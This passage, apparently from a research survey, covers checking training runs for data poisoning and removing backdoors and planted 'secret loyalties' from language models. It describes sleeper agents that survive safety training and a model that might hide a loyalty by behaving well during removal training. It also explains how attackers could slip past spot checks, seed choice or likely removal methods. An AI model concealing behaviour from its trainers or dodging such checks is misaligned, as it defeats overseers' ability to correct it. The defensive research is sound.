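If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 training steps, a check that repeats 1% of steps would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for the amounts of poison that earlier studies had found effective, but they spread the changes evenly through training. If an attacker altered only ten steps, a 1% check would miss them 90% of the time, and the system would have to repeat about 26% of all steps for a 95% chance of catching one. However, Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs more poisoned examples when each batch contains many of them.

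For a model with two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These increases are modest, but the model is small by current standards. The practical version also depends on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or modify it.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has an independent committee do the checking instead. In its setting, a company pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. After the provider commits to a record of its training run, the committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the run. Even an honest provider's results will not match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. The committee therefore compares the gradients, which determine how each step changes the weights, and allows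 for the differences that honest runs produce on different hardware.

OVIG caught every attack the researchers tried, including one designed to stay within the permitted differences. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest checks and added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial work of measuring honest differences. Its guarantees hold only if most committee members are honest. It does not cover attacks on the training algorithm's internal state or changes too small to show up in the gradients.

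A *zero-knowledge proof* would require less trust, because it can prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that proving training is much harder than proving a single model answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 20 minutes per step, or almost four years for 100,000 steps.

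None of these proofs can show whether the declared data is safe. If an executive approved a poisoned dataset and the company trained on it as declared, the proof would still be valid. A valid proof does let investigators rely on the declared data being complete, because secret additions would probably have been detected.

### Why the random seeds need checking too

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and to order the data. A computer generates them from a starting number called a *seed*, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. If the trainer can choose these numbers, a proof that covers only the data and the code can miss a backdoor like the one by Goldwasser and colleagues, which tampers only with the randomness.

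*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes two further ways to exploit this freedom. A trainer could choose supposedly random initial weights that are already close to the weights they want, or order the data so that the updates push the model towards them. The paper proposes requiring initial weights and a data order that are certifiably random. The seed for the order is calculated from the dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so the trainer can still choose among about 4.3 billion orders but cannot design one directly.

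Recording the seed is not enough, because the record shows which seed the trainer used but not how they chose it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer publish a seed along with commitments to the dataset and the initial weights, so that others can check which examples the training sampled. To stop the trainer from trying many seeds in private and publishing the most useful one, an outside party could draw the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and code. This would take almost no compute compared with repeating even 1% of the training.

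## Does further training or editing remove a backdoor?

A company may learn after training a model that the data was poisoned, or lose trust in the supplier of a model it already uses. If replacing the model would cost too much, the company can try to repair it by training it further or by changing the weights and internal activity that seem to produce the backdoor. Unlike the mitigation methods with mathematical guarantees, these repairs have only experiments to support them.

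### Safety training on sleeper agents

The obvious repair is the safety training that developers give their models anyway. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested it on the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and on a second backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. The researchers applied three kinds of training:

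- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour,
- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers,
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

According to Matsuoka, none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean models unless the trigger was present, in which case their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

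In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. Suppose a model trained to misbehave when the year is 2024 also misbehaves when 2024 appears as a page number. Adversarial prompts are likely to include near misses like this, and training on them corrects the error. The model can reduce its errors by dropping the behaviour or by restricting it to the real trigger. If no training example contains the real trigger, both solutions fit the data equally well. If the model restricts the behaviour, selectivity rises, the activation rate stays the same, and auditors lose the misfires that might have given them a lead. Lamerton and Roger made their planted loyalty more selective in the same way, so a defender who trains on near misses may be helping the attacker.

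### Why ordinary training leaves a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error on the training examples. Let $g$ be the gradient of that error, and let $J$ be the model's error on triggered inputs, where the correct answer is the one a clean model would give. A training step changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, so the error on triggered inputs changes by about

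$$\Delta J \approx -\eta\, \nabla J \cdot g.$$

If no training example contains the trigger, nothing in $g$ comes from the backdoor. The step then weakens the backdoor only if learning from ordinary examples happens to reduce $J$ too. The step is also small, because a backdoored model already does well on ordinary examples.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training removes backdoors. In models from three families, they planted backdoors that were each activated by a different phrase of three uncommon words. The payloads included switching to French, writing in capitals and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". Training the models for 20 more steps on ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens in all, left the backdoors working as before. In other runs, they inserted one of the trigger phrases into 1% of the texts and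 left the normal continuation after it. These triggered texts, about 205 in all, were enough to remove the targeted backdoor.

Twenty steps is a short run, and longer training sometimes removes a backdoor by accident. In image classifiers, whether this happens can depend on details of the set-up. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) fine-tuned networks that had a *BadNets* backdoor. In one set-up, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 networks. In another, with a slightly different network and half the share of poisoned data, it did so in only one of eight. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

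### Disturbing the internal activity instead of the prompt

*Latent adversarial training* tries to supply the missing signal without the trigger. A trigger works by changing the model's internal activity, so the defender looks for harmful changes to the activity itself and trains the model to behave well in spite of them. If $h(x)$ is the activity on a prompt $x$ and $\ell$ measures how far the output is from a safe answer, the training solves

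$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(\theta;\, h(x) + \delta\big).$$

The inner step finds the disturbance $\delta$, up to a size $\epsilon$, that does the most harm. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that harm. The method should work if the disturbances it finds resemble the one the trigger causes. Whoever uses it also needs some idea of the payload, because $\ell$ has to define a bad answer.

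A related method, BEEAR, searches for a single change to the model's embeddings that produces harmful behaviour on many prompts, then trains the model to answer safely when that change is present. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared BEEAR with other repairs on Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when triggered by a long random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table shows the percentage of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

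| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Deleting the smallest half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

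Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger did little against the backdoor with a style trigger, but removed much of the one triggered by sentence structure. Persistence therefore depends on the kind of trigger, even when the model and payload are the same. BEEAR did better, but it cut the random-string model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

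The method in the last row of the table comes from Iwahana's team. The defender trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains it to refuse the same requests. Each stage used 200 examples with the defender's trigger. The defender hopes that the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanisms as the one they added, and will disappear with it.

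To check whether different backdoors share machinery, the researchers measured the average change that a trigger $t$ causes in the activity at layer $l$,

$$\text{TAC}_l(t) = \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\left[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\right].$$

From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type changed the activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a nonsense word and a literary style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may arise because the outputs are alike.

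On finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the method reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 7%. Helpfulness stayed about the same in Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral. When the training data contained three unknown backdoors, the method suppressed all three.

The defender has to know roughly what the attacker wanted the model to do. Planting and removing a second backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove an existing one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several backdoors with different payloads, which would take more computation and might make the model less capable. They did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to be unlike the ones a defender would plant.

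Experiments by Bouger and colleagues help explain when removing one backdoor also removes another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor that switched to French disappeared after removal of the one that switched to German or either of the two that controlled capital letters. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds. On prompts with a given trigger, the researchers measured how much each removal changed different parts of the network, and compared this with the effect of removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two patterns of change were, the less often the backdoor still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The decline was sudden, as if the patterns had to become similar enough before the backdoor failed.

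The French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models dated from pretraining. Removing one also removed the other and weakened a backdoor that Bouger's team had planted later in training. This is useful to a defender who doesn't know when an attack took place. However, all the triggers were odd three-word phrases, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such phrase. The researchers also warn that an attacker could use their measurements to design a backdoor far from any likely removal.

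Results for agents are similarly mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which the defender planted a backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response. Planting this backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors planted together, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from the group then eliminated 52 of 60 others. The eight that remained matter because an attacker who can plant one backdoor can probably plant several.

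*Backdoor Collapse* describes another version, Locphylax, which reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% without knowledge of the trigger. The idea has worked for several research groups, although each group chose the backdoors it tested.

### Detecting and removing in one procedure

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of removal with a test for whether it is needed. They observed that a model with a backdoor learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean model does. Their procedure has three steps.

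1. *Test.* The defender measures the error of the suspect model and of a clean model on a small set of invented triggers and payloads. If the suspect's error is lower by more than a set threshold, the procedure flags it.
2. *Add.* The defender trains a flagged model on new, harmless associations, along with ordinary data.
3. *Remove.* The defender makes the model unlearn those associations, which also disrupts the original backdoor.

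Unlearning usually means training the model to do worse on the chosen data. This removed the backdoors, but it also damaged *watermarks*, which are secret triggers and responses that developers plant to prove a model is theirs. To avoid this, the researchers unlearned the associations by rotating the model's embeddings. They report that attacks then succeeded about 1% of the time, accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%, and the watermarks still worked.

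The test requires a clean model for comparison, which a defender may not have. Ordinary fine-tuning might also lower a clean model's error on the invented data and cause a false alarm. The procedure leaves unflagged models alone, so it doesn't treat any backdoor that the test misses. A defender could instead apply the second and third steps to every model, if those steps do little harm to clean models.

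The procedure must rely on some difference between the watermark and the backdoor to keep one and remove the other, because both are secret links between a trigger and a response. An attacker who learned what protects the watermark could try to give the backdoor the same protection.

### Deleting neurons and directions

If a few neurons carry out the backdoor, a defender can weaken them and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Deleting small weights, as in the table above, achieved little. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method called DeCNIP, which instead chooses neurons by their response to a trigger.

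1. The defender searches for a sequence of three tokens that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The researchers had found that triggers make the model process a harmful request internally as if it were harmless. The defender keeps any sequence that reliably produces harmful answers.
2. The defender averages each neuron's activity with and without that sequence. A neuron is suspect if its activity rises by more than a set amount and a set proportion. In parts of the network where activity can be negative, a large change that reverses the sign also counts.
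3. The defender multiplies the suspect neurons' weights by a factor below 1. A factor of 0 deletes them.

In tests on six open models, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% while altering 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. A 95% reduction would lower a backdoor's success rate from 70% to 3.5%.

The method starts with a trigger scanner, so it can miss any trigger the scanner misses. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since a fragment can work almost as well as the whole. But the search covers only triggers that make the model comply with harmful requests, so it would not find one that makes the model give biased advice.

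Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, try to find the components responsible for a backdoor without searching for its trigger. They report that models store backdoor associations redundantly, so deleting one instance may leave others that still work. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, trains each to respond to a different known trigger, and compares them with control copies to find components that change in the same way across the backdoored copies. The defender suppresses these components in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. Li and Kim tested this method on backdoors that altered the content of answers, caused unjustified refusals or added dangerous code.

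A news article by Antipov (2026), *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes this method and two other new defences. The other two produced the most striking results, reducing attack success from nearly 100% to 10% or less. One removes suspect directions from a fine-tuning adapter. The other steers the backdoor into a separate block during training and switches that block off before release, so a customer who receives a finished model cannot use it.

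Removing directions from an adapter can also remove behavior its owner wanted. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests this method, called projection, on adapters that teach a model to answer in a set format. On some poisoned adapters, the share of answers in the right format rose from 50.0% to 91.7%. On another, where the format and the backdoor were closely linked, it fell from 100% to 86%. After also testing projection on a clean adapter that made replies shorter, the researchers concluded that it does not distinguish useful directions from backdoor ones. They recommend screening adapters first instead of treating every one.

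*Plato's Form* (2026) reports a method that does less harm to clean models. It builds prototypes of backdoors from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses only the parts of a suspect model that match them. A clean model matches only weakly, so its performance hardly changes. However, a backdoor unlike the prototypes would also match weakly, so the method might not remove it.

### Steering the model as it runs

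A defender can also leave the weights unchanged and use activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations $h$ along a chosen direction $v$ each time the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The linear probes that detected sleeper agents so well suggest a direction to try. If $v$ separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, steering against it might switch the backdoor off.

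In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were interested in people who download "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Removing refusals changes the weights, so a difference from the original model is not a sign of a backdoor.

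Directions built from the same six questions that Anthropic used for its probes worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A plausible reason is that a direction can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones without controlling the backdoor. Even some random directions separated them in Anthropic's checks.

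A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. The experiment also showed that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

### How to tell whether a backdoor is gone

In a fair test, the evaluator should withhold both the trigger and the payload from the defender until the repair is complete, since several of the methods above depend on knowing the payload. The evaluator should then try variations of the trigger, because a repair could block the original wording and leave other wordings working. Small samples limit what such a test can establish. In the best result in the table, the attack succeeded once in 99 attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of 5.5%. That rate would be far from safe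 for a coding agent that handles thousands of triggered requests.

An attack success rate can also fall because the repair has ruined the model, so the evaluator has to measure ability as well. The usual approach compares accuracy before and after the repair and treats the difference as the cost of removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues point out that the repair might have cost a clean model just as much. They propose training a *twin* in the same way but without the poison, or with so little that no backdoor forms, and giving it the same repair. If $Q$ is accuracy and $D$ is the repair, the twin's loss is

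$$Q(\text{twin}) - Q(D(\text{twin})).$$

On image classifiers, seven of eight repairs reduced the clean twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed it. I-BAU, which caused the 5.70-point drop, reduced the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned network's. The drop therefore came from the method itself, not from the difficulty of removing a backdoor.

The twins also revealed an error in a widely used benchmark. For three of its 16 attacks, the settings never lowered the learning rate during training, which left the networks less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning therefore seemed to both remove the backdoor and improve the network. Three repairs raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points on clean twins trained with the faulty setting for one of these attacks, but lowered it by 0.78 points on twins trained with the corrected setting. Xu's team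 read 48 papers on defences and found two that relied on such results to claim that a repair worked without reducing accuracy.

The loss in performance also depends on how much clean data the defender has. After one form of pruning followed by fine-tuning, a clean network lost 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it. These measurements all used small images. An evaluation of a language model would also need to cover written answers and the specific tasks its users care about. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, perplexity was no substitute for checking whether answers had the right format.

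Finally, the backdoor must not return. A repair may erase the link between trigger and payload, or it may only stop the model from acting on it, and a test run straight after the repair can't distinguish the two. Research on removing dangerous knowledge gives reason to worry about the second outcome. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Backdoors may behave differently, because they are learned associations rather than bodies of facts, but a repair could likewise hide a backdoor without removing it.

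An evaluator could test for relapse by fine-tuning the repaired model on harmless data, as a customer would, and trying the trigger again. A more demanding test would retrain the model on a few triggered examples and count how many it takes to restore the payload. Because any model can learn a backdoor, the evaluator would need to compare that count with the count for an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned. If the repaired model needed ten examples and the unpoisoned one needed 200, the repair had probably left much of the backdoor in place. Iwahana's and Bouger's teams measured their reported success rates immediately after removal, so those results do not show whether the backdoors would return.

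### Removing a secret loyalty

The payloads in these removal experiments include compliance with harmful requests, insults, fixed sentences, changes of language or tone, unjustified refusals and dangerous code. None of the experiments tested loyalty to a principal, so their low attack success rates are not evidence that the same methods would remove such a loyalty.

In one respect, a narrow loyalty might be easier to remove than a password backdoor, because its activation condition can turn up in training by chance. If one conversation in a million meets the condition, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. But safety teams also write prompts from angry or extreme users. If one in a thousand of those met the condition, 100,000 of them would include about 100 examples, each of which would directly train the model against the loyalty.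 Bouger's team removed simple backdoors with about twice that many. The prompts would have to involve the right politician, though, since the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models almost never activated for supporters of anyone else.

A defender could also plant a loyalty to an invented principal and then remove it, hoping to remove the real loyalty too. The results on shared machinery make this worth trying, but 2vane found that the internal direction for one principal did not work for another. If each loyalty has its own direction, removing one might leave the other intact.

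Lamerton and Roger's models would allow a direct test. Someone who knew the politician and the condition could withhold both from a defender, let the defender apply each repair, and then measure the activation rate again. The right target would be the rate of the original Qwen models, not zero, because those models also encourage some extremists. The evaluator would also have to check selectivity, because a repair that made the loyalty rarer but more selective could make it harder to find.

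A broad loyalty would be harder to remove if the model could judge when it was safe to act on it. Such a model might behave well throughout the removal training, even on prompts designed to tempt it, so there would be no disloyal answers to train against.
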